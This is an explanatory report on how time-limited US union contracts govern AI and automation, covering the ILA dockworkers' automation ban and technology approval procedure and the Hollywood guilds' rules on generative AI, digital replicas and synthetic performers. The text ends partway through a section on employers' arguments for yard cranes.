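# Time-limited collective agreements as an instrument of AI governance

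## What is a time-limited collective agreement, and how can it govern AI?

No employer bound by the dockworkers' main contract may develop a fully automated terminal at a container port on the US East or Gulf Coast before 1 October 2030. The rule is part of a collective agreement, a binding contract between a union and one or more employers on pay and working conditions. The union is the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and the employers, mostly shipping lines and terminal operators, bargain through the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). USMX's *Master Contract* (2026) defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction" and applies the ban to container-handling equipment as well as to whole terminals. The ban lasts for the contract's fixed term of six years, from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2030.

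Some of the most detailed binding rules on AI and automation at work are in time-limited collective agreements. In 2026, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) renewed their Hollywood contracts with rules on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. All three contracts end in 2030.

### How US collective bargaining works

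The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs most private-sector bargaining in the United States. Once a majority of the workers in a defined group of jobs choose a union, it becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in the group, including nonmembers. The employer may not make side deals with individuals that undercut the contract, though individuals can often negotiate better terms, as film stars do. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) has this role for longshoremen, clerks, checkers and maintenance workers from Maine to Texas. A crane operator who would give up the automation ban for a higher wage cannot do so alone.

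The employer and union must then bargain in good faith, which means meeting at reasonable times with a real intention of reaching agreement. If either side raises a mandatory subject, meaning wages, hours or other conditions of employment, the other has to bargain about it. An employer that wants to change one of these generally has to wait for agreement or for impasse, the point at which further bargaining would be futile and the employer may impose its last offer.

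It is not fully settled whether the decision to bring in AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* says it is, wherever AI does work that belongs to union-represented employees. A good precedent for the union is *Fibreboard* (1964), in which the Supreme Court required a company to bargain before contracting out its maintenance work. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote separately in that case that employers had no duty to bargain over investment in labour-saving machinery, and in *First National Maintenance* (1981) the Court excused an employer from bargaining over its decision to close part of its business. Employers still have to bargain over the effects of such decisions, such as severance pay. Using a chatbot to write the copy a reporter used to write looks closer to *Fibreboard* than to a closure, while a terminal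 operator buying an automated crane could cite Stewart's opinion. If the contract has an explicit clause on AI, the union doesn't have to argue the question while the contract is in force.

The law also does not require either side to reach an agreement. In Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university rejected a union's proposed AI clause, kept the use of AI in its "sole discretion" and offered to discuss concerns in a joint committee.

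On the docks and in film, rival employers bargain as a group. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the studios and streaming services, and the employers bound by the resulting agreement are called signatories. Under US law, this multi-employer bargaining requires the consent of both sides. It suits technology rules because a studio that accepts a limit on generative AI knows that its main competitors have accepted the same one. On the docks, the ILA can also refuse to work the ships of any carrier that does not subscribe to the contract.

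A deal between negotiators is tentative until the union's members ratify it, which the unions' own rules require but federal law does not. ILA (2025) reported that nearly 99% of voting dockworkers approved their contract, and WGA (2026) reported 4,282 writers in favour and 456 against. Actors approved theirs with 91.4% of the vote, but Screen Daily put turnout at 19.3%, so fewer than one in five eligible members voted yes. Members vote on the whole package, so they cannot approve the wages and reject the AI clause.

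While the contract runs, the union normally promises not to strike in exchange for grievance arbitration, a private procedure in which a neutral arbitrator decides whether someone broke the contract. On the docks, a complaint goes first to a local committee of three management and three union representatives, then to a national committee of sixteen from each side, and to an arbitrator if that committee deadlocks. The end date matters because the union can then strike again, which is its strongest form of pressure, and the employer can again lock workers out.

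### Expiry, sunset clauses and reopeners

People easily confuse the expiry of a whole contract with two narrower devices, the sunset clause and the reopener.

In most of the contracts discussed here, the AI rules expire with the whole contract, on the same date as the wage scale and the health plan. They do not lapse immediately, because the status quo rule keeps most working conditions in place until the parties agree or reach impasse. In the dock contract, the formula by which new dockworkers climb to full pay continues in "subsequent Master Contracts", but the ban on full automation is tied to the present term. The negotiators plainly knew how to write a rule that outlives a contract and chose not to do so for automation. The ban has lasted because the successor agreement, the contract that replaces an expiring one, renewed it. S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract, which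 ran out in September 2024, also prohibited fully automated terminals and equipment during its term.

A sunset clause ends a particular rule on a set date unless the parties renew it. The DGA and the studios wrote one in 2008, when it was not yet clear how online video would make money. DGA's *Sideletter No. 35* (2008) set terms for programmes made for the internet and mobile devices, but under its Section F only the rules on payment for reuse were to expire, because "conditions in this area are changing rapidly". They were to expire on the same day as the main contract. The clause also provided that they would be "of no force and effect thereafter", which seems meant to stop them from carrying over while the parties bargained, and it committed both sides to meet at least sixty days before the expiry date.

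A reopener lets the parties renegotiate a stated subject before the contract expires, while the rest stays in place. University of Oregon's *Article 45* (2026), a bargaining draft between the university and its graduate employees' union, proposes a contract that runs to 15 May 2030, with a reopener on 15 May 2028. Each side could choose four articles to renegotiate, with at least 180 days' notice. Other reopeners depend on an event. Under an appendix to the dock contract, if a court or agency strikes down any part of the agreement that reserves container work for ILA members, sixty days' notice ends that agreement and either side may renegotiate the entire Master Contract. The article on new technology has no reopener of its own, so an unexpected advance in port automation would not by itself reopen negotiations before 2030.

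### Why an end date appeals

Technology changes faster than the rules for it. Precise rules go out of date, and rules vague enough to last require very little. One response is adaptive governance, which means making rules with plans to revise them as facts change. Unions were practising a version of this long before AI. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the parent union of the NewsGuild, claims in *It's in Your Contract* that AI may be moving fast but the union's contracts "are moving faster".

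Employers also start from the fact that the technology is changing, but conclude that they need flexibility. A *New York Times* spokesperson told the Columbia Journalism Review that the paper favours safeguards "while leaving flexibility to iterate as the technology evolves". She was describing a company policy, which the company can revise alone. A contract with an end date gives the employer some of that flexibility, but only when the contract expires, and then only with the union's agreement or after a dispute.

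The case for using these agreements to govern AI therefore rests on the testable claim that a fixed end date forces people who know the work to review the rules. Some evidence supports this. The contract of Local 798 (2025), the New York make-up artists and hair stylists, requires the parties to meet at least ninety days before it ends in February 2028. Writers and studios first agreed terms for new media in February 2008, and WGA's *Sideletter on Literary Material Written for Programs Made for New Media* (2017) lists revisions in 2011, 2014 and 2017, one for each three-year contract. As for knowledge of the work, MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) describes a 2025 agreement in which the health care company Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of its unions set out to give workers a voice in every phase of AI use.

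One reason for doubt is that the whole contract is renegotiated at once, so AI competes with every other issue for attention. When the writers ratified their contract in 2026, their union's president spoke first of putting the health fund on a sustainable path. Another reason is that terms are getting longer in Hollywood, where the 2026 contracts run four years instead of the usual three, according to ABC News' *Hollywood directors reach tentative 4-year deal with studios and streamers*. Some unions do not rely on the end date alone. Technology staff at the *New York Times* won a joint committee on generative AI that must meet twice a year if the union asks, though a right to discuss is much weaker than a right to renegotiate.

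### The main contracts

Seven agreements matter most. For the writers, actors and directors, the table gives each guild's approximate total membership during the 2023 negotiations. This is larger than the number who work under the contract in any one year.

| Contract | Parties | Start | End | Workers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, film and TV | WGA; AMPTP | 2 May 2026 | 1 May 2030 | 11,500 |
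| Actors, film and TV | SAG-AFTRA; AMPTP | 1 July 2026 | 30 June 2030 | 160,000 |
| Directors | DGA; AMPTP | 1 July 2026 | 30 June 2030 | 19,000 |
| East and Gulf Coast docks | ILA; USMX | 1 October 2024 | 30 September 2030 | 24,000 |
| West Coast docks | International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU); Pacific Maritime Association | 1 July 2022 | 1 July 2028 | 22,000 |
| Video games | SAG-AFTRA; game companies | 8 November 2022 | 31 October 2028 | 2,500 |
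| Commercials | SAG-AFTRA; advertisers' and agencies' Joint Policy Committee | 1 April 2025 | 31 March 2028 | Drawn from SAG-AFTRA's 160,000 |

The directors' contract dates are based on the start date in the DGA memorandum of agreement and the four-year term announced in DGA (2026). TheWrap's *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump* reported that the directors' ratification vote in June completed the studios' round of bargaining with all three guilds. The figure for the East Coast docks covers 14 ports and comes from FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

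The three commercial, West Coast and video-game contracts expire between March and October 2028, and the other four expire between May and September 2030.

An agreement's AI rules can also be in force for much less time than its stated term. *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, lists a six-year term for the union's video-game agreement with employers including Activision, Electronic Arts and Take 2. But performers ratified it only in July 2025, after an eleven-month strike, so its AI rules will have been in force for a little over three years when it ends. On ratification, SAG-AFTRA said it would keep building on the AI protections as uses of the technology "settle and evolve", as quoted by Comics Beat.

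The contracts in the table also restrict automation to different degrees. Some West Coast terminals are already automated, and S&P Global reported that the ILWU had limited success in offsetting the allowances it had made for automation in earlier contracts. The union did secure a set number of mechanics at the automated terminals.

### How common AI clauses are

Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) found no comprehensive data on how many US union members have such provisions in their contracts, and the available figures measure different things.

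The most quoted figure comes from journalism, where the NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios in July 2026 that between 85 and 90 of the union's contracts had explicit AI provisions (*Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, 2026). This is the union's own tally, which Axios reported without checking each contract. An earlier NewsGuild count was "more than two dozen", so the trend is hardly in doubt. Schleuss said in TheWrap's *AI Arrives at the Newsroom Bargaining Table* that he expects every future newsroom contract to mention AI.

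In *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed over 500 US union contracts across industries and collected technology provisions from more than 175 of them. These figures do not show how common AI clauses are, because the inventory includes long-standing provisions and covers all kinds of workplace technology, and Kresge did not set out to draw a representative sample. WageIndicator's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation in Collective Bargaining Agreements* gathers examples from other countries but does not give a count.

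Equitable Growth surveyed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025. About 38% reported at least one contract provision on automated management or surveillance, meaning software that tracks workers or helps to decide their schedules, pay or discipline. The most common provision was a duty to notify workers about such tools, and the rarest was a right for workers to see the data. The 38% is uncertain because it reflects what members believe is in their contracts, and more than 40% said they were unsure. It also leaves out generative AI clauses unrelated to monitoring, which writers and journalists have fought for.

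These figures describe a minority of the workforce. Unions represented about 16.5 million US workers in 2025, or 11.2%, according to an Economic Policy Institute analysis cited by Axios. The share was 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance.

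## What must a film studio do before it uses AI?

Hollywood contracts impose duties on a studio for particular uses of AI, such as giving a writer a chatbot's draft, copying an actor's voice or inventing a human-looking character. None of them requires the studio to get general permission to use AI. Some uses require one person's consent, while others only require the studio to notify a union. If the studio uses an AI-generated character in a human role, it also has to justify the choice.

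The 2026 deals mostly amend texts from 2023, so a studio has to read the two together. The writers' 2026 memorandum changes one paragraph of the AI article. The WGA notes in its summary that anything the negotiators did not amend remains unchanged.

### Writers

Article 72 of the writers' contract, which was added by a memorandum, WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), begins by defining generative AI (GAI) as AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content, including written material". ChatGPT and Midjourney are among its examples. The definition excludes "traditional AI", which covers both the established tools for computer-generated imagery and visual effects and software for operational or analytical work.

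The rest of the article depends on who counts as a writer. The companies agree that "because neither traditional AI nor GAI is a person, neither is a 'writer'". Only a writer can produce "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts, treatments and other work that earn pay and credit, so AI output is not literary material.

If a studio generates a screenplay with a chatbot and hires a writer to fix it, Article 72 requires the studio to treat that writer as the first writer of the screenplay, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members that the guild updated in November 2026. The studio cannot call the job a rewrite, which pays less than a first draft. Nor can it use the chatbot's draft to reduce the writer's credit or take away "separated rights", the rights that the author of an original script keeps, such as publishing it as a book. These protections cover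 AI text that nobody has published or exploited before, so they would seem to exclude an AI-written novel already on sale.

The studio must also tell the writer if any material it hands over came from AI or includes AI-generated text. It cannot require a writer to write with AI software. A writer who wants to do so needs the studio's consent and must follow its policies.

A studio can still generate as many AI drafts of a script as it likes, but it can't save money by paying a writer less to improve one. Washington Examiner's *Hollywood writers gain protections from artificial intelligence replacements* (2023) reported that the guild had convinced Hollywood not to produce or modify scripts with generative AI, but the agreement's text is narrower. Article 72 gives the guild much less protection if a studio films an AI draft without hiring a writer.

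Under paragraph G of the article, as worded in 2026, each company must meet the guild "at least semi-annually at the request of the Guild" to discuss its "use and intended use of GAI" in development and production (WGA 2026). Written By, the guild's magazine, reported that the guild had met every major studio individually. The studio can insist on a confidentiality agreement, so guild staff may learn things they cannot tell members. Nothing obliges the studio to change its plans afterwards. Paragraph G also preserves the guild's separate right under federal labour law to seek information it needs to enforce the article.

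The guild's advice to members sometimes goes further than the contract. For example, the guild tells writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings because it considers a transcript to be free written work.

### Actors and their digital replicas

A digital replica is a digital copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, distinguishes two kinds for principal performers. A producer creates an employment-based replica in connection with the actor's job on a particular film or show. An independently created replica is one the producer did not make, such as one the actor already had, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

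If a studio scans an actress on set and later generates a shot of her crossing a bridge, it is using an employment-based replica. If it licenses a voice model that a retired actor commissioned for himself and uses it in a film he never worked on, the replica is independently created.

A studio can now make a replica of an actor from footage it shot for the film, without a scan. The 2026 deal clarifies that a replica made without the actor's physical participation still counts as employment-based and carries the same protections. Otherwise a studio could have tried to avoid the consent rules by using software that doesn't need a scan.

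Consent has to be specific. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), which the 2026 deal amends, requires the producer to describe the intended use in reasonable detail. The actor must sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the employment contract. Under the 2026 deal, the producer also needs an "articulable business reason" for seeking consent to a scan, but it does not have to volunteer that reason, so an actor who wants to know it will probably have to ask.

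A producer can digitally alter a performance without further consent as long as the result does not go beyond the work as "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the 2026 deal, "scripted" refers only to a script that the actor had by the last day of performing the scene. A producer therefore cannot write new lines during editing and treat them as part of the script.

The 2023 text also exempts post-production work on such things as wardrobe, noise, timing and pitch. LRI Online's *Beyond the Screen* quotes the list as ending with "an adjustment in dialogue or narration or other similar purposes". This easily covers fixing a mispronounced name and probably doesn't cover changing what a character confesses to, but the list contains no test to distinguish the two.

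Pay is meant to be based on what a human performance would have cost. When a producer uses an employment-based replica for a new scene in the same film, it estimates how many days the actor would have needed to perform it in person and pays for those days. For an independently created replica, the 2026 deal sets the minimum at the day performer rate, the contract's basic rate for a day's acting. The actor also earns residuals, the payments for reuse, if a human giving the same performance would have earned them.

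Producers may currently use a replica to dub an actor's performance into another language without the actor's consent. The 2026 deal will require consent, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. A film that starts shooting in June 2027 could therefore reach cinemas the next year with its lead actor dubbed into Spanish by AI without his consent.

During a strike, a producer may not use an actor's replica if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without this rule, a studio could keep production going with replicas of striking actors. The studio may still make post-production changes during a strike if they are exempt from the consent requirement.

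Studios must also protect the replicas they hold by limiting access to people with a legitimate business need and making commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use or copying. A studio that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for the contractual protections unless the union approves the new owner's financial responsibility and the new owner promises in writing to follow the rules and accept arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot unreasonably withhold approval. The transfer rules address a weakness of collective agreements, which normally bind only the companies that sign them.

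Producers also may not use fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except for security, such as a fingerprint lock on set. They may not use a replica of a minor to depict the child nude or in simulated sexual activity.

### Synthetics and the value test

A synthetic looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The best-known example is the AI-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood. Under the actors' contract, a character is a synthetic only if all of the following are true:

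- The producer made it with generative AI, for a role for which it hired no human performer.
- It gives the clear impression of being a human performer, and the producer intended this.
- Nobody could recognise it as an identifiable performer.
- No human supplies its voice.

An animated dragon is therefore not a synthetic, because nobody would take it for a person. An AI-generated face with a live actor's voice is not a synthetic either, as SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replicas* confirms. A studio could use that combination to avoid the rules on synthetics, though it would have to pay the voice actor. A studio needs a specific performer's consent if it gives a character a principal facial feature, such as the eyes, that people would recognise as that performer's.

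The bulletin also describes a synthetic as "wholly synthetic and not based on an actual performer", which is stricter than the contract's definition. If a studio altered an actor's scan until nobody could recognise the actor, the resulting character would not be a synthetic by the bulletin's standard. It might not be a replica either, since a replica has to be of someone identifiable.

A producer that wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain. In the 2026 deal, producers also accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They said they "do not intend" to use a synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. This statement is in a memorandum of understanding, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. "Do not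 intend" is weaker than "will not", but the union can take a violation to arbitration and seek damages.

The comparison is with digital replicas as well as live actors, because the contract allows digital replication to count as human performance for this purpose. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, explained the reason in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. Producers often justify synthetics by pointing to scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person, and many such scenes might justify a synthetic if the comparison were only with a live actor. But a replica can also be shown falling off a building, and using one gives a union member pay and consent rights. Crabtree-Ireland sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities", so he expects the comparison to greatly narrow the use of synthetics.

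His argument may go too far. If a replica can do everything a synthetic can, almost no synthetic would pass, and the studios presumably did not think they were signing a ban. Insiders told TheWrap that the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", and an arbitrator would probably look for a meaning that allows a few cases. Crabtree-Ireland himself mentioned the case of a character who is synthetic in the story.

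Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, sees an advantage in leaving the term open, since the two sides can work out what is acceptable on real projects. The open wording also gives studios room to argue. In 2023 the actress and director Justine Bateman objected that the earlier rules on synthetics gave studios "a green light" to use them instead of hiring people. The value test addresses part of her objection, but a studio that can make its case may still use a synthetic.

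### Directors

While negotiating a job with a director, a studio must disclose whether and how it will use AI on the project. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reported that the 2026 contract also gives directors control over any AI-generated footage. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) sums up the rule as "footage is footage", meaning that the director directs it whether it comes from a camera, a computer or another technology.

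According to the rest of the guild's guide, a television production can have only one director, who directs all the originally scheduled principal photography and gives all notes to cast and crew. A studio that generated a battle scene without the director's knowledge would seem to break these rules, much as if it had sent a second director to film it. Control over generated footage does not let directors veto the use of AI, however. It gives them the same authority that they have over camera footage, which usually does not include the final cut.

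The 2026 contract also keeps the directors' 2023 AI sideletter, which bars studios from delegating members' work to generative AI. AMPTP's *2026 DGA MOA* (2026) renews all sideletters except where the parties expressly agreed otherwise. DGA (2026) describes the rule on delegation as a requirement that a person do its members' work. The guild's members include assistant directors and unit production managers, whose scheduling and paperwork may be easier to automate than directing. Employers will also pay for a new programme to help members learn new skills.

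### Selling scripts and performances as training data

The writers' 2026 memorandum added a requirement that studios give written notice when they license scripts for AI training. It applies when a studio licenses them to an unaffiliated third party, for payment, to train a "public-facing commercially available" generative AI system meant to generate new material.

A studio owes no notice under this rule if it trains its own model on its own scripts or licenses them to a sister company. The rule also appears not to cover a system that the buyer keeps for internal use. The duty arises when the studio grants the licence, so the guild may hear of the deal only after it is signed, and the rule sets no deadline for giving notice.

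After the notice, the guild can ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". Under the memorandum, which is the binding text, payment is only a subject for that meeting, although the guild's guide for members suggests that the notice itself must cover any payment to writers. A studio can therefore comply without paying writers anything. Sending a notice does not secure the guild's agreement, though, because the guild has reserved the right to argue that training on writers' work breaches the contract or other law.

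The actors' contract has almost the same rule for recorded performances. The directors' contract has its own disclosure rule on licences to train commercial systems, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a comparison of the three deals by the law firm Jackson Lewis.

### Commercials and video games

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for commercials requires producers to pay for using synthetics, whereas the film contract applies a test. If a synthetic appears in a commercial with at least one human principal on camera, the producer must pay 1.5 session fees within 30 days of the first broadcast, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A session fee is the minimum for a day's work on a commercial. The producer also owes pension and health contributions, which take account of the further fees a human would have earned. TheWrap reports that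 people in the industry call this kind of payment the "Tilly Tax".

An advertiser therefore knows the cost in advance and does not have to show that the synthetic adds anything. A film studio has no fixed fee it can pay instead, and its argument that the synthetic adds something may fail. The fixed fee removes the saving on the performer's session, but it does little to discourage an advertiser that wants a synthetic for another reason, such as avoiding a shoot.

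The commercials contract is closer to the film contract in how it treats replicas. *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (Johnston, Rothaus et al., 2025) describes a framework for replicas that produce new performances without the performer present. According to DLA Piper, the performer earns the same use fees as for appearing in person, including the holding fees that keep a commercial available to the advertiser.

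The video-game agreement also requires consent and disclosure for replicas, but performers can suspend their consent to the generation of new material while a strike lasts. In film, the ban applies to the producer automatically, so actors don't have to take a step that might annoy an employer. The game agreement also sets a higher minimum payment when a replica voices a chatbot that talks to players in real time, a use that barely arises in film.

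### A worked example: the hotel clerk

Suppose a low-budget thriller has a hotel clerk with six lines in one scene. An actor could play the part in a day, but the producer wants to generate the clerk with AI, including the voice.

The producer must first classify the clerk, which is a synthetic because it looks human, resembles nobody in particular and has no human voice. The producer must then determine whether a human would otherwise play the part. The producer could argue that without AI the scene would be cut for lack of budget, so no actor is losing a job. The union would reply that the clerk is in the script and that actors regularly play hotel clerks. The wording leaves room for this dispute, but the union's argument seems stronger.

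The producer then notifies SAG-AFTRA, and bargaining begins on a fixed schedule. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take roughly a month, so the producer needs to start well before booking the location and the rest of the cast. The two sides bargain over "any appropriate considerations", which would include money and might also include, for example, a part for a union member elsewhere in the film.

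The producer also has to show significant additional value, and some arguments are much better than others.

The test concerns value to the film, whereas the obvious benefit of using AI, a lower cost, goes to the producer. SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026) gives the minimum for a day's acting on a low-budget film as $834, or about $1,017 with the 22% pension and health contribution. The producer could answer that the money saved would go into the film, but $1,000 would hardly make a significant difference.

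Being able to rewrite the clerk's lines during editing without calling anyone back doesn't justify using a synthetic performer either, because a replica of a hired actor could speak the new lines, with the actor's consent and for pay. Nor does danger justify it if the clerk goes through a window, since a replica could perform the stunt on the same terms.

The producer's best argument is that the story calls for a synthetic face, for example because the clerk turns out to be a machine and the director wants the face to seem slightly wrong from the start. This is close to Crabtree-Ireland's example of a synthetic character. The union could still reply that actors have played robots since the first films about them, and that an effects team could distort a replica's face. Without an agreed definition, it is unclear which side an arbitrator would favour.

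If the talks fail, the producer can hire an actor, or use a synthetic performer anyway and risk arbitration. For one small part, a month's delay to save about $1,000 makes no sense, which is the kind of deterrent the union wants. The delay could be worthwhile for a studio that wants a synthetic lead in a series, or dozens of small synthetic parts covered by one negotiation. The first serious disputes will probably come from cases like those.

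The producer also has duties to the director. The director controls the footage of the clerk, and the producer should have disclosed the plan to use a synthetic performer while the two were negotiating the job. It is less clear what the producer owes a director who signed before anyone thought of using one.

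## What must a port operator do before it automates?

Under Article XI of the ILA's Master Contract with USMX, a port operator on the US East or Gulf Coast may not order new technology until it has completed a procedure with the union. The article also bans some equipment outright. A film studio, by contrast, may buy any AI system, since its duties arise only from particular uses.

### What no procedure can approve

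The ban on full automation covers only what is "devoid of human interaction", so on a plain reading it doesn't apply if one person in an office supervises twenty cranes. Its clearest target is a terminal like the one in Long Beach, California, where autonomous trucks and cranes entirely replace human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. Much of the protection for jobs therefore comes from the article's rules on staffing.

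Article XI also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the quayside cranes that lift containers on and off ships, even if a union member controls every movement. Remote control of cranes in the storage yard is allowed, as explained below.

A local union cannot waive either ban, because local agreements must be consistent with the Master Contract.

### Approval before purchase

For everything else, the operator must complete the procedure in Section 4 before it buys "any equipment, software, or hardware" that the article covers. The contract includes a sample letter in which the operator certifies that it has not bought anything associated with its proposal. Without this rule, an operator could order the machines and then tell the union, and later an arbitrator, that refusing them would waste millions of dollars. But the rule also means that the operator has to negotiate the staffing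 of a system it doesn't own, while the supplier's price may change.

The procedure works as follows:

1. The operator writes by certified mail and email to the co-chairs of the New Technology Committee, which has three members from each side, and notifies the affected local unions. The letter must explain the technology's effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity. It must also propose staffing levels, describe any new work and changes for each craft, and promise training.
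2. The operator and the local unions have 120 days from the date of the letter to negotiate how to introduce the technology. The co-chairs help if necessary.
3. During these talks, the operator may run a trial of up to 30 days, "or as reasonably feasible", to check that the technology works as the letter described.
4. If the local parties agree, the co-chairs have up to 30 days to review and approve the deal.
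5. If they don't agree, the committee has 30 days to resolve the open issues.
6. If the committee fails, the issues go to arbitration within 30 days. The arbitrator, for which the contract names J.J. Pierson and Richard Adelman, must issue an award within 30 days after the arbitration ends. The award is final and binding.

The union can use this procedure to delay a technology and influence its staffing, but it can't veto the technology. The operator may go ahead once the parties agree on staffing and workforce protections or "upon completion" of the procedure, which ends with arbitration if it hasn't ended earlier.

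It is less clear whether an arbitrator could reject a technology altogether. The local talks concern "implementation", which suggests that the dispute is about how to introduce the technology. But the committee must approve changes to each craft's way of working, and an arbitrator settling that question might find none of the proposed changes acceptable.

Each agreement or award covers only one port or terminal. An operator that wants the same machine in Savannah and New York has to negotiate twice, and may end up with different staffing at each port.

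The procedure also depends on who installs the equipment. The ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority over automated cranes at Norfolk, claiming that the authority had interfered with the union's contract with its terminal operator. A federal judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so the union can file again (FreightWaves, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). Virginia law prohibits state agencies such as the authority from bargaining with unions, so the authority negotiates contracts through an operating company (World Port Development, 2026). That company is a USMX member.

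### A dispute on the calendar

Suppose a terminal operator wants twenty new yard cranes that its staff would run from an office, and the local union objects to the proposed staffing. The operator sends its letter on 4 January 2027, and the two sides never agree.

| Date in 2027 | Days since letter | Latest date for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 0 | (The operator sends its letter) |
| 4 May | 120 | Local agreement |
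| 3 June | 150 | Committee decision |
| 3 July | 180 | Referral to arbitration |
| 2 August | 210 | Award, if the hearing ended on 3 July |

The last row is unrealistic because it leaves no time for a hearing. The contract sets a deadline for the award once the hearing ends, but doesn't limit how long the arbitration may last. If the hearing ended on 30 July, the award would be due by 29 August, and the operator could place its order in September.

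Both sides must agree to extend these deadlines, but Article XI does not specify what happens if one side misses one. The contract's ordinary grievance procedure is stricter, because the side that complained wins if no local hearing takes place within 30 days and the senior co-chairs have not extended the period.

A wait of seven or eight months matters much less for a crane than for a software update. APM Terminals ordered 34 battery-powered yard cranes for its Elizabeth, New Jersey, terminal in the second quarter of 2026, and deliveries will run until the end of 2028, according to Crane Hot Line's *APM Terminals Orders 34 Electric RTG Cranes* (2026). On a similar schedule, the last cranes from an order placed in September 2027 would arrive in the spring of 2030, only months before the contract expires that September. A dispute that began after early March 2030 could outlast the contract.

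### The bypass for minor technology

An operator can skip Section 4 for "minor technology" if both co-chairs agree. The technology must not alter staffing or job functions, or reduce working hours. The operator still has to ask before buying, and the co-chairs have 15 days to answer. In the sample request letter, the operator also promises to present the technology to the local union within two weeks.

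This test is strict because a tool that saves each clerk half an hour a day reduces working hours even if nobody loses a job. A replacement radio system would probably pass. The union can also refuse the bypass without giving a reason. According to the sample letter, the union's co-chair is Dennis Daggett, who led the ILA's public campaign against semi-automated cranes.

### The compromise on yard cranes

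Those cranes nearly prevented the contract. *ILA targets rail-mounted gantry cranes amid impasse in port labor talks* (Angell, 2024) describes how they work. Rail-mounted gantry cranes, or RMGs, straddle a long stack of containers and carry boxes between the ship's side and the truck lanes. An operator in an office can run several at once, depending on how busy the terminal is. Rubber-tired gantry cranes, or RTGs, do similar work on wheels, and traditionally each has its own driver on board. RMGs need less space between stacks, so a terminal can store more containers on the same land.

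RMGs had been at work in Virginia since 2007 and at Bayonne, New Jersey, since 2014, and earlier contracts had not stopped them. In the 2024 talks, the union had firmly declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation. The final contract allows remote operation but limits the number of jobs it can save. RMGs already in place keep running with their existing staffing. For an RMG or RTG that arrives after the contract's signing:

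- an ILA operator may work remotely but must control the vertical and horizontal movement of containers when the crane serves ships or trucks;
- there must be at least one operator per machine while gate and vessel operations run at the same time;
- when the terminal is only working ships, the local parties negotiate the staffing, and both the ILA's international leadership and USMX must approve it.

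These rules do not clearly cover overnight restacking. Angell noted that RMGs can restack containers at night for delivery in the morning. The rule on control mentions ships and trucks but not restacking, and the fixed minimum of one operator per machine applies only when ship and truck work happen at the same time. A port operator could argue that cranes may restack largely by themselves if there is enough human interaction to satisfy the general ban.

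The two sides also promised to use technology that helps crane operators. An appendix lists anti-sway controls, cameras, position sensors and obstacle detection. According to the appendix, these aids let a person work with gaps of two inches between containers. Disputes about the aids go through the Section 4 process, including arbitration.

Early accounts of the deal did not always match the text. Before the contract was public, Labor Notes reported that the union had won one added job per semi-automated crane, even at terminals that already used them, and that the new jobs in New Jersey would be in maintenance. Article XI does not promise added jobs for existing cranes. According to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025), Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, claimed "full protections against automation", while Matthew Leech,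 chief executive of the terminal company Ports America, told Bloomberg that the deal separated automation from other technology that improves efficiency. Lloyd's List (2025) reported that employers gave up their automation demands in exchange for new language on technology. Leech's description is closer to the text than Daggett's, since the union accepted new cranes that it had tried to keep out.

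### What each side wanted from the cranes

The employers' main argument, in USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024), was that most ports have no room to expand and can handle more cargo only by packing containers more densely. They cited an unnamed terminal that was limited to 775,000 containers with traditional equipment. They claimed that it nearly doubled its volume with rail-mounted gantry cranes (RMGs), and that its workforce grew from about 600 people a day to nearly 1,200.

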